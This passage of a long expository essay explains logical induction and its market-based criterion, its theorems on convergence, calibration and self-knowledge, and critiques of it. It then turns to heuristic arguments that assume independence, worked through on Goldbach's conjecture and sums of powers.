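Once the theorem has been proved, the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world, even though nobody will ever prove either A or B individually. If the prices stay the same, the trader can exploit the market by repeating the purchase every day.

The lower bound excludes traders that win only by raising their stakes. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. One trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Its first three profits are $2, $20 and $200. But while it holds the shares, its net worth in worlds where the sentence is false is −$4, then −$38, then −$378, so its net worth has no lower bound. A trader that never holds more than one share makes only 20 cents per swing, but it is never more than 40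 cents down, so it does exploit the market.

### Why strategies must be continuous

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct uses the traders' strategies to set each day's prices, but the strategies depend on those same prices. For some strategies, no suitable price exists. For example, a trader can profit at every possible price on a self-referential sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying one share if the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. At 40 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader makes 60 cents by buying. At 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and the trader keeps the full sale price.

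Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that a strategy's orders change continuously with prices. A continuous version of this trader could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and in between order 100 × (0.50 − p) shares at price p (in dollars). At exactly 50 cents, its order is zero. The sentence is false at that price, because its price is not below 50 cents, but the trader has no shares to profit from. In general, a continuous strategy that buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another does neither at some price in between.

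Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee continuity by letting traders build their orders only from past and present prices and fractions, using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero. These operations can approximate a sudden switch as closely as one likes. In effect, a trader responds to prices only to a finite precision, which it may choose.

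*Market Logic I*, a later essay on the same kind of market, describes a slightly looser rule. A strategy may switch suddenly from buying to selling at 3 cents, as long as it accepts any order between the two at exactly 3 cents. The prices then come from a more general fixed-point theorem.

Continuity also determines how a logical inductor treats such sentences over time. Suppose each day n has its own sentence, equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of the day-n sentence approaches 80 cents as n grows. In their analogy, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. Becoming sure that it will be raises your credence above 80%, which makes the claim look false, and becoming sure that it won't be has the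 opposite effect. The market settles so near 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether the price will be above or below it. Each sentence still has an ordinary truth value, which anyone can find afterwards by computing that day's price precisely enough.

### Finding prices that leave no profit

The algorithm has three parts. One of them, the market maker, sets prices against a single trader. Suppose this trader acts as if a share in one sentence were worth 70 cents, and orders 10 × (0.70 − p) shares at a price of p dollars. It would buy two shares at 50 cents and sell two at 90 cents. Its order is zero at 70 cents, so the market maker sets that price.

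If a second trader orders 5 × (0.40 − p) shares, the two orders add up to 9 − 15p, which is zero at 60 cents. At that price, the trader with the higher valuation buys one share and the other sells one. If a trader wants to buy at every price, no price makes its order zero, so the market maker charges a full dollar, and a share bought for a dollar can never make a profit. If a trader wants to sell at every price, the market maker sets the price at 0.

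With many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adds the number of shares ordered to each price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys shares only in sentences priced at 1 and sells shares only in sentences priced at 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

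Applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to that list. With the 70-cent trader alone and a starting price of 60 cents, the rule moves the price to a dollar, then alternates between 0 and a dollar forever. The market maker instead tries lists of fractions in turn until it finds one at which the trader could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. At 69 cents, for example, the 70-cent trader buys a tenth of a share and could gain 3.1 cents. That is acceptable on day 5, when the limit is 1/32 of a dollar, but not on day 6, when it is 1/64. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the trader can never gain more than a dollar in total.

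### Combining every trader into one

The market maker can stop one trader from exploiting the market, but the criterion requires this for infinitely many traders. The other two parts of the algorithm combine them all into a single trader, while preventing the losses of some from cancelling the gains of others.

The budgeter limits how much a trader can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5, its past trades have lost $3 in some plausible world, and its new order could lose another $4 there. Only $2 remains in that world, so the budgeter halves the whole order. It repeats the calculation for every plausible world and applies the largest cut it finds. A trader that has used up its budget in some plausible world may not trade again. The budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader that would never have reached its limit. Past winnings add to what a trader may risk, so successful traders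 can place larger orders and unsuccessful ones lose their influence on prices.

The trading firm then lists every polynomial-time trader. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the firm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program has not produced a valid strategy when its time runs out, it makes no trade that day. Trader number k joins the firm on day k, with one copy for each budget of b whole dollars, and the firm multiplies each copy's orders by 1/2^(k+b). These weights limit the combined loss of all the copies to $2. The firm can compute its total order on any given day because only finitely many traders have joined and a sufficiently large budget does not change a trader's orders.

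Each day the firm combines its members' strategies, and the market maker sets prices to counter the combined strategy. If some trader exploited this market, a version of that trader with a large enough budget would too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on everything else, so the firm would also exploit the market. But the market maker never lets the firm gain more than $1. Therefore no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and the prices are a logical inductor.

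The proof's limit on an individual trader's gain can be very high. For example, trader number 10 with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/2¹⁵, or 1/32,768. The firm's gain stays below $1 and its other members lose at most $2, so this trader's gain times 1/32,768 must stay below $3, which means the gain itself must stay below $98,304. Traders further down the list have higher limits.

The algorithm has no explicit rule, such as conditionalisation, for revising a credence when a theorem is proved. Instead, a new theorem rules out worlds, which changes how much each trader may risk and therefore the prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. In their shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism is not very transparent. They never meant the algorithm for practical use, since it searches through price lists by brute force against an ever larger collection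 of programs.

### How the criterion differs from a Dutch book

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. Hacking limited the bookmaker's knowledge, whereas logical induction limits a trader's computing time. In one sense, this hardly limits the information available to traders, because for any digit of pi, however remote, some program on the firm's list has the right answer written into it.

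Such a program can win money without exploiting the market. Suppose that D, the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd, is false, but the market prices it at 99 cents until the deductive process settles it. A trader that sells one share a day makes 99 cents a day until then. If the price then drops to 0, the trader's gains stop at a fixed sum, so the criterion permits a credence of 0.99 in D today, just as it permits 0.5. If the market made similar mistakes about infinitely many digits, a single trader might profit from all of them, and the criterion would then forbid the pattern.

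In another respect the criterion demands more than avoiding Dutch books. A Dutch book must make money in every possible case, while exploitation requires unlimited gains only in some plausible worlds. Suppose the axioms never settle A, and its price is 50 cents on the first day and halves every day. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total. It loses that money in worlds where A is false, so it has no Dutch book. But its net worth grows by almost a dollar a day in worlds where A is true, which always remain plausible. The market is therefore exploitable, even though A is never settled.

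### Sentences that nobody ever settles

In the bets behind Weatherson's axioms, a bet pays out only when someone proves the sentence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that a market with this rule would predict whether a sentence will be proved, not whether it is true. If the axioms never settle a sentence, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares in every plausible world. Exactly one of A and "not A" is true in each world, so a share of A and a share of "not A" are together always worth a dollar, even if neither ever pays out.

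The valuation also brings classical logic into the market. If A costs 50 cents and "not A" costs 45, a trader that buys one share of each is 5 cents ahead in every world, and it can repeat the purchase daily while the prices last. *Market Logic I* argues that logical induction therefore provides no independent support for classical probability. According to the essay, an earlier draft of the theory did the same with an explicit rule that let traders exchange one share each of A and "not A" for a dollar. The essay also reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic. In that version, the prices of A and "not A" need not add up to a dollar, but they do conditional on "A or not A".

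The essay is right about the addition rule. Its point parallels Williams's discussion of non-classical Dutch books, where the probability theory that the argument supports depends on which cases are counted as possible. But the point is not an objection to using time-limited traders to decide which patterns a reasoner should notice, and Eisenstat's version suggests that this method can work without classical logic.

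### Bets as games

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the valuation gives no special treatment to the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", so a logical inductor need not meet the Gaifman condition, which ties the credence in a universal claim to the credences in its instances. They also object that the market takes the output of its deductive process as given, which leaves no explanation of why anyone should trust the axioms behind that process. They would like that trust to be justified by the profits of traders who rely on the axioms.

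"Logical Induction" first considers basing payouts on a finite check. On day t, a share in "there is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)" could pay out if the claim holds when x and y are limited to numbers up to t. This fails if F(x, y) means that x is at least as large as y. The claim is then false, because no number is the largest, but it passes every finite check, because t is at least as large as every number up to t.

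They solve this by making each share an entry in a game, devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, between a verifier who defends the sentence and a falsifier who attacks it. If the sentence begins with "there is", the verifier chooses a finite set of numbers and the claim narrows to "one of these works". If it begins with "for every", the falsifier chooses the set and the claim narrows to "all of these work". When no such phrases remain, a calculation determines who receives the dollar. The digit claim D already reduces to a calculation, so the game doesn't change a bet on it.

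In the game for the twin prime conjecture, the falsifier might choose 1,000. The verifier can answer with 1,019, since 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. If the conjecture is true, a program that searches for the next pair will always find an answer, even if no accepted axioms prove the conjecture.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a market in which polynomial-time programs trade these tickets and play the games. Buyers of a sentence play against buyers of its negation. They argue that no program can exploit the market and that every price converges. They also state a theorem about what they call constructive truth. The price of a sentence converges to $1 if some program has a strategy for defending it that beats every computable opponent, and to $0 if some program can always defeat it. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover sentences for which neither side has such a strategy.

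The theorem cannot hold as stated if a program can compute the market's prices, as the construction seems to allow. To see why, let G be a self-referential sentence, like the one behind Sawin and Demski's result, that is equivalent to "for every k and N there is a day after N on which the price of G is below 1/k".

1. Suppose that G is true. Whatever k and N the falsifier chooses, the verifier can compute prices until it finds a suitable day. It always wins, so by the theorem the price of G converges to a dollar. But then the price eventually stays above 50 cents, and G is false.
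2. Suppose that G is false. Then for some particular k and N, the price never falls below 1/k after day N. The falsifier can choose those two numbers and always win, so by the theorem the price of G converges to 0. But then G is true.

The gap in the proof is probably its assumption that games end. The rules let a player pass while it works out a move, with no deadline. A falsifier that is bound to lose can pass forever, so the verifier never collects its dollar and eventually runs out of money for new tickets. Since Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count only a trader's cash when they define exploitation, a verifier with a perfect strategy but an unfinished game has not exploited the market. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it values shares in every plausible world, whether or not they have paid out.

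## What logical induction guarantees, and what it does not

Before 2016, researchers had proposed many properties that a reasoner uncertain about mathematics should have, such as calibration, respect for logical relations and sensible guesses about remote digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve in their shorter account of the theory. They designed logical inductors to meet only two of these, computable prices and resistance to exploitation by any efficient trader, and report that the other ten follow. The typical proof supposes that a market lacks some property, then describes a trader that would exploit the market.

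### Convergence and coherence in the limit

As the number of days n grows, the price Pₙ(A) of any sentence A approaches a limit, P∞(A). If a price kept swinging between two levels forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share at each low and selling it at each high.

The limiting prices are also coherent, because they meet three conditions:

- If the axioms prove A, then P∞(A) = 1. Otherwise a trader could buy a share of A every day after the proof, as with "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents.
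- If the axioms refute A, then P∞(A) = 0. Otherwise a trader could sell a share of A every day after the refutation.
- If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B). Suppose the limits were 0.6 for "A or B", 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Once the process had released the theorem and the prices had settled, a trader could buy a share of "A or B" for 60 cents each day and sell one share each of A and B for 70 cents. The shares cancel out in every plausible world, so it would keep the 10 cents.

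The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over complete theories. The price of D, the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd, must approach 1 if D is true and 0 if it is false. Demski's algorithm already achieved this. Logical induction is distinctive for its theorems about the price on day n of the nth sentence in a sequence. Day n may come long before the deductive process settles that sentence.

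### Believing theorems ahead of their proofs

Suppose a program outputs a theorem Aₙ for each n, in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. If the axioms instead refute every Aₙ, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms do not prove this general statement. They do prove each claim of the form "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", since one can run the program on that input. Each claim is quick to write down, but running the program to check the nth one may take 10ⁿ days. For every large enough n, a logical inductor still gives the nth claim a credence above 0.99 by day n.

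To see why, suppose that the day-n price of the nth claim fell below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process proved the claim, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and then look for the next cheap claim. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk. The criterion sets no deadline for profits, so the trader would exploit the market even if the proof of the nth claim took 10ⁿ days to arrive. For the same reason, the theorem gives no bound on how long the prices take to become accurate.

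Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often announced results without proofs. After Hardy has verified enough of the claims, he starts to believe later ones, even though he cannot prove them.

A logical inductor also learns relations between sentences that it cannot yet settle. Suppose a program quickly lists groups of k sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each group is true. Then the sum of the nth group's prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying a share of every sentence in a group when the sum was too low, or selling one of each when it was too high. Likewise, if they prove that exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the sum approaches 3, even when nobody can tell which three are true. These results include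 inductive coherence, the standard that Garrabrant and other colleagues had proposed earlier in 2016.

### Three results on calibration

A reasoner can give sensible credences and still look badly calibrated. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each cluster are all true if a particular remote digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give each claim a credence of 0.5. The table shows her record if the first five digits turn out to be even, odd, even, even and odd.

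| Claims so far | Proportion true | Average credence minus proportion true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 111 | 0.91 | −0.41 |
| 1,111 | 0.99 | −0.49 |
| 11,111 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each new cluster contains about 90% of all the claims so far, so the record depends mostly on the last digit. The calibration theorems have to allow for sequences like this.

They apply to any sequence A₁, A₂, … that a program can list quickly and whose sentences the axioms all prove or refute. Let T(A) be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. To check some days and ignore others, one gives each day a weight wₙ from 0 to 1. The weights must have an infinite sum, and an efficient program must be able to express each one as a continuous function of the prices up to that day. The average bias after n days is

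b(n) = [w₁(P₁(A₁) − T(A₁)) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(Aₙ) − T(Aₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

*Simple calibration* gives weight only to days when the price Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between two chosen numbers, a and b. The weights must vary continuously with the price, so they rise gradually from 0 at each end of the range. For example, if the range is 0.7 to 0.8 and the weights rise over a width of 0.01, a price of 0.75 gets weight 1 and a price of 0.705 gets weight 0.5. If the weights have an infinite sum, the weighted frequency of true claims either converges to a number from a to b or, without converging, comes arbitrarily close to some number in that range infinitely often.

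*Recurring unbiasedness* means that, for any permitted weights, b(n) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. This is stronger than simple calibration, which a forecaster can cheat. If too few of her "80%" claims have come true, she can improve her record by also stating 80% for claims she is sure are true. Weights that select only those added claims would give an average bias of −0.2.

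*Unbiasedness from feedback.* b(n) is guaranteed to converge to 0 if, in effect, the answer to each claim with a weight above 0 is available before the market has to price the next such claim. Formally, only the days f(1), f(2), f(3), … may have a weight above 0, where f is an increasing function, f(k) is always greater than k, and a program can compute f(k) in time polynomial in f(k). A program must also be able to find the truth value of the claim for day f(k) in at most a fixed multiple of f(k+1) steps.

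If even and odd digits both keep turning up in the clusters, the reasoner's average bias passes through 0 again and again, as recurring unbiasedness requires, but it never converges. The feedback condition ensures convergence. Suppose one checks a single claim, computes its digit, and waits to check another until the day number exceeds the number of steps the computation took. The average bias on the claims checked this way must converge to 0. One can select claims this way from any sequence of this kind, but the selected days may be enormously far apart.

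Prompt answers matter because a trader that gets the result of each bet before placing the next can stake a fraction of its current wealth each time, so it never loses more than it started with. Without prompt answers, it may have to leave more and more money in open bets.

### The digits of pi

Logical inductors also learn frequencies. A sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, … is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a given market, if the weighted frequency of true sentences converges to p for every permitted choice of weights. This is much like an irreducible pattern in the Benford test, except that the methods for selecting a subsequence may also use the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p for every such sequence that a program can list quickly.

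The claim "the nth digit of pi is odd" is too easy on day n to illustrate this theorem. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so it can list the true claim, "odd" or "even", for each n. By provability induction, the day-n price of the true claim approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. On the usual definition, Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and for n = 4 it has far too many digits to write down.

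If these digits are pseudorandom in the required sense, the day-n price of "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7" approaches 10 cents, and the price of "digit number Ack(n, n) is odd" approaches 50 cents. If the second price kept returning to 60 cents, a trader could sell one share, wait until the deductive process settled the digit, and sell another the next time the price was that high, gaining 10 cents per sale on average. Each statement's price eventually goes to $0 or $1, but until then it stays near the frequency. A more general version of the theorem gives 0.5 for the clusters by testing only weights that do not put too much on any one stretch of days.

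A logical inductor therefore cannot forever give probability 0.9 to half of these parity claims and 0.1 to the rest, as someone who follows only Hacking's or Garber's rules could, but it may still do so for the first ten thousand claims.

### Unsettled sentences and self-knowledge

By the non-dogmatism theorem, P∞(A) lies strictly between 0 and 1 if the axioms neither prove nor refute A. If the price of A sank towards 0, a trader could exploit the market by buying ever cheaper shares for no more than a dollar in total, as in the earlier example of a price that halves every day. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that P∞(A) is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ for any A that the axioms do not refute, where C is a fixed positive number and k is roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs A. This lower bound is therefore higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones.

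Another theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as set theory. Someone who gave each axiom an independent credence of 0.5 would have credence 0 that all of them were true. A logical inductor's limiting credence that all of them are true is above 0, provided that they are consistent with the axioms it starts from.

Garrabrant and colleagues define the credence in A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. For example, if "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12. Despite such errors, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added, so all the theorems apply to them too.

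A logical inductor's credences about its own prices also become more accurate over time. If the day-n price of the nth sentence in a quickly listed sequence lies clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, then for large n the same-day price of the claim "this price is between 0.6 and 0.7" is close to 1. Today's price for a sentence is also close to the inductor's current expectation of its price on a given later day, so the inductor cannot keep giving a claim a low price while predicting that the price will soon be high.

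Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that she will later be more than 95% confident of a claim, her credence in the claim, given that supposition, is at least about 0.95. The theorem needs a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one because of self-referential sentences. One example is a sentence equivalent to "my future credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If she supposes that her future credence will be exactly 0.5, she should be nearly certain that the sentence is false, but if she supposes only that it will be extremely close to 0.5, she can give the sentence a credence of about 0.5.

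### Universal claims

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms do not prove it. By non-dogmatism, a logical inductor's credence in it stays below 1 forever, however many even numbers anyone checks. Yet for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n credence in "every even number from 4 to f(n) is the sum of two primes" approaches 1, because each of these statements is a theorem and a program can write it down quickly without computing f(n).

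Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic has a credence approaching 1 that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols, but its credence that the axioms are consistent does not approach 1. They also prove that if a program runs forever and the axioms do not prove that it does, the inductor's credence that the program will eventually stop stays above 0, while its credence that the program will stop within f(n) steps approaches 0.

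For many purposes, confidence about every case that could arise in practice may be enough. Certainty about every true universal claim of this kind would lead to the problem Sawin and Demski identified, a limiting credence of 0 in some more complex truth.

### No guarantee for today

None of these theorems gives a day by which the prices will be accurate. No program can compute, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit. With such a program, one could compute the limiting prices to any desired accuracy. But those prices are coherent, and no program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic.

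Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. Someone could replace a logical inductor's first million days of prices with random numbers, and all the theorems would still hold. The criterion therefore places no bound on the error in today's credence in D, or in any other single claim, and no finite record of a reasoner's credences could show whether she meets it.

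Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, criticise probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. At any finite stage, we do not know how close the current figure is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that, for finite beings, a near miss is no better than a distant one. Statisticians also rely on theorems about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve.

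Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, but its limiting prices are probabilities of this kind. The objection has less force against the theorems about day n, because those concern prices that a program computes on that day. Even so, one cannot tell from the price whether the market has learned the relevant pattern yet. For future work, Mercier and colleagues suggest allowing inconsistent worlds and requiring certainty of B given both A and "if A then B". That is close to Garber's proposal, which leaves credences before the proof almost unconstrained.

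Running time is another obstacle. The known algorithm searches by brute force, and no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. Suppose one could. For each day n, take the sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". An efficient program could compute the price and list whichever is true, the sentence or its negation. By provability induction, the day-n price of the listed sentence would approach a dollar. But if the original sentence is true, its price is below 50 cents. If it is false, its price is at least 50 cents, so its negation's price is at most about 50 cents, because the two prices must add up to about a dollar. In both cases the listed sentence's price stays well below a dollar, which contradicts provability induction.

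Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". The deductive process releases theorems in an order the reasoner does not choose, so the theory does not answer Savage's question about when a calculation is worth the effort. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and does not estimate how much computation a given task will need.

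### From prices to decisions

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a limited search that the other program will cooperate too. It uses only proof, not weaker evidence. Logical induction could supply a credence between 0 and 1, but an agent would still need a way to choose actions.

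Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, offer a criterion for choices instead of prices. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its competitors are hypotheses, which are typically programs with limited running time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

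- In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- It may reject a hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate infinitely often only if it has tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations. On those tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose that at step t the agent can take either a known payment x or the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ, which pays 1 or 0. The payment x may change from step to step. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the sensible policy as follows:

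1. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly x. It never breaks its promise, so the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must eventually be at least x.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests pay 0.5 on average, which is more than the hypothesis promised. The agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49, and the same argument works for any promise below 0.5.
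3. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, it must actually earn about the larger of x and 0.5. It can do this only by choosing the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known payment when x is above 0.5, apart from a vanishing proportion of mistakes.

The criterion also covers decisions in which a logically omniscient agent cannot choose the best option. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and that the other would give a higher reward. An agent that meets the criterion can learn to take the 0.5.

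The theory connects uncertainty about mathematics with action, but it shares the main weakness of logical induction. An agent must learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets, but it need not do so at first. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing time on any given problem. Their agent also considers only the reward from its present decision, not the effect on later ones.

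### What follows for trained neural networks

No trained neural network is known to satisfy the logical induction criterion, so the theorems do not show that any language model is calibrated about mathematics. A network with fixed weights and a fixed limit on its reasoning cannot satisfy the criterion. Apart from random variation in its answers, such a network gives a sentence the same credence every day, so its credences already equal their limits. A logical inductor's credences are coherent in the limit, but no program can compute coherent credences for all of arithmetic. This argument does not apply to a system that keeps training or reasons for longer each day, but no finite test could show that such a system meets the criterion.

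A network that fails the criterion can still be well calibrated on the questions people ask it. Its credences might match the frequencies on every competition problem and be wrong only on sentences that nobody will ever write down. Logical induction shows that a program can learn calibrated credences about unproved mathematics without being logically omniscient, at least when answers arrive soon enough. *ARCHES* expresses hope for a theory of bounded reasoning that could predict the results of machine learning experiments. Logical induction does not make such predictions, so only experiments can show how well a particular model's confidence matches its results.

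## Heuristic arguments that assume independence

The theorems about logical induction put no limit on the error in today's credence for any single conjecture. Number theorists still form confident opinions about single conjectures, often from a short calculation that treats the primes as if they were randomly distributed. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the principle behind such calculations. The principle is to multiply the probability of A by the probability of B to estimate the probability of "A and B" when no relation between them is known, and to revise the estimate if a relation is later noticed.

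People used such arguments before there was a name for them. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam used one to argue for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before anyone proved it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists similar arguments about logic puzzles and patterns in Conway's Game of Life, but finds little earlier work on stating the rules for such arguments.

### Goldbach's conjecture

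A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be an even number n that is not the sum of two primes. One can estimate the chance that a given n is a counterexample in four steps:

1. Ignoring order, there are n/2 ways to write n as a sum of two positive whole numbers.
2. By the prime number theorem, a number up to n is prime with probability about 1/ln n.
3. If the two numbers in a pair are independent, both are prime with probability 1/(ln n)².
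4. If the pairs are also independent of one another, the chance that none of them consists of two primes is (1 − 1/(ln n)²) to the power n/2.

| n | Expected pairs of primes | Actual pairs of primes | Estimated chance of no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 6 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 28 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 127 | 2 in 10²⁶ |

The chances fall so fast that their sum over all even numbers above 10,000 is only about 2 in 10²⁴. Someone who has checked every even number up to 10,000 can use that sum as her estimate of the chance that a counterexample exists. Checking further removes more terms from the sum and lowers the estimate. Under Demski's distribution over complete theories, by contrast, an agent who is certain of arithmetic learns nothing from checking cases.

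The expected numbers in the table are too low, mainly because the calculation treats the two members of a pair as independent. If n is even and one member is an odd prime, the other member is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and other primes also changes this chance, sometimes lowering it. Together, the known corrections raise the expected number by at least about 30% for every large even n, which makes a counterexample even less likely.

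The same oversight ruins the estimate for odd numbers. The four steps give a chance of about 2 in 10²⁶ that 10,001 is not the sum of two primes, but in fact it is not. Two odd numbers have an even sum, so one of the primes would have to be 2, and the other would be 9,999, which is divisible by 3.

Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of doubt. The primes might happen to fall in an unlucky pattern, or someone may notice a relation that overturns the calculation. The figure of 2 in 10²⁴ covers only the first. A sensible person will doubt Goldbach's conjecture more than that, but the method does not determine how much more.

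### Sums of two cubes

The equation x³ + y³ = z³ shows how large a revision can be. If x is at least as large as y, the sum x³ + y³ lies between x³ and 2x³, a range of x³ numbers that contains about 0.26x cubes. If being such a sum is independent of being a cube, each sum has about a 0.26/x² chance of being a cube. There are x possible values of y, so the expected number of solutions for a given x is about 0.26/x.

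The sum of these terms over all x grows without limit, though very slowly. Christiano and colleagues expect about one solution with x up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. If solutions for different x are also independent, there is almost certainly a solution somewhere. But a search up to a million finds none, and the estimate gives that outcome a probability of only about 5%.

The solutions are not independent. Doubling x, y and z in one solution gives another, but allowing for multiples reduces the expected number only to about 61% of its original value. A more important dependence comes from a formula, known for centuries, that turns any solution into a much larger one with different proportions. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none in positive integers, and the probability of a solution falls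 from 1 to 0.

For fourth powers, the terms shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small, and the first estimate of the chance of a solution is 2.8%. It falls to 2.3% when one checks x = 6 and finds no solution, and to 1.4% when one allows for multiples. Two further corrections, for the uneven spacing of fourth powers and for their remainders on division by 5, raise it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases makes the estimate tiny, and there is in fact no solution.

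The method has also done better than Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive integers. The independence estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, though very rare ones. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

### What a heuristic estimator would do

Christiano and colleagues want to make this kind of reasoning as precise as proof. A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a purported proof of a statement is valid. Their counterpart to it is a heuristic estimator, which takes the formal definition of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate based on those arguments. It does not search for arguments itself. To get a probability for a claim, one uses it to estimate the quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

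They want an estimator with six properties:

- It estimates a stated constant, such as 7, correctly.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, it never returns a negative estimate of X, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
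- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

Two of these, on irrelevance and independence, are still informal. The rest rule out some simple estimators. For example, suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds that the arguments have proved. Let A and B be two quantities, each either 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1.

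A small logic circuit shows how assuming independence can produce an estimate, and how that estimate can be wrong. The circuit has three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate bits is 1. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives each intermediate bit a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs. The estimate is too high because the two intermediate bits depend on a common input and therefore agree more often than independent bits would.

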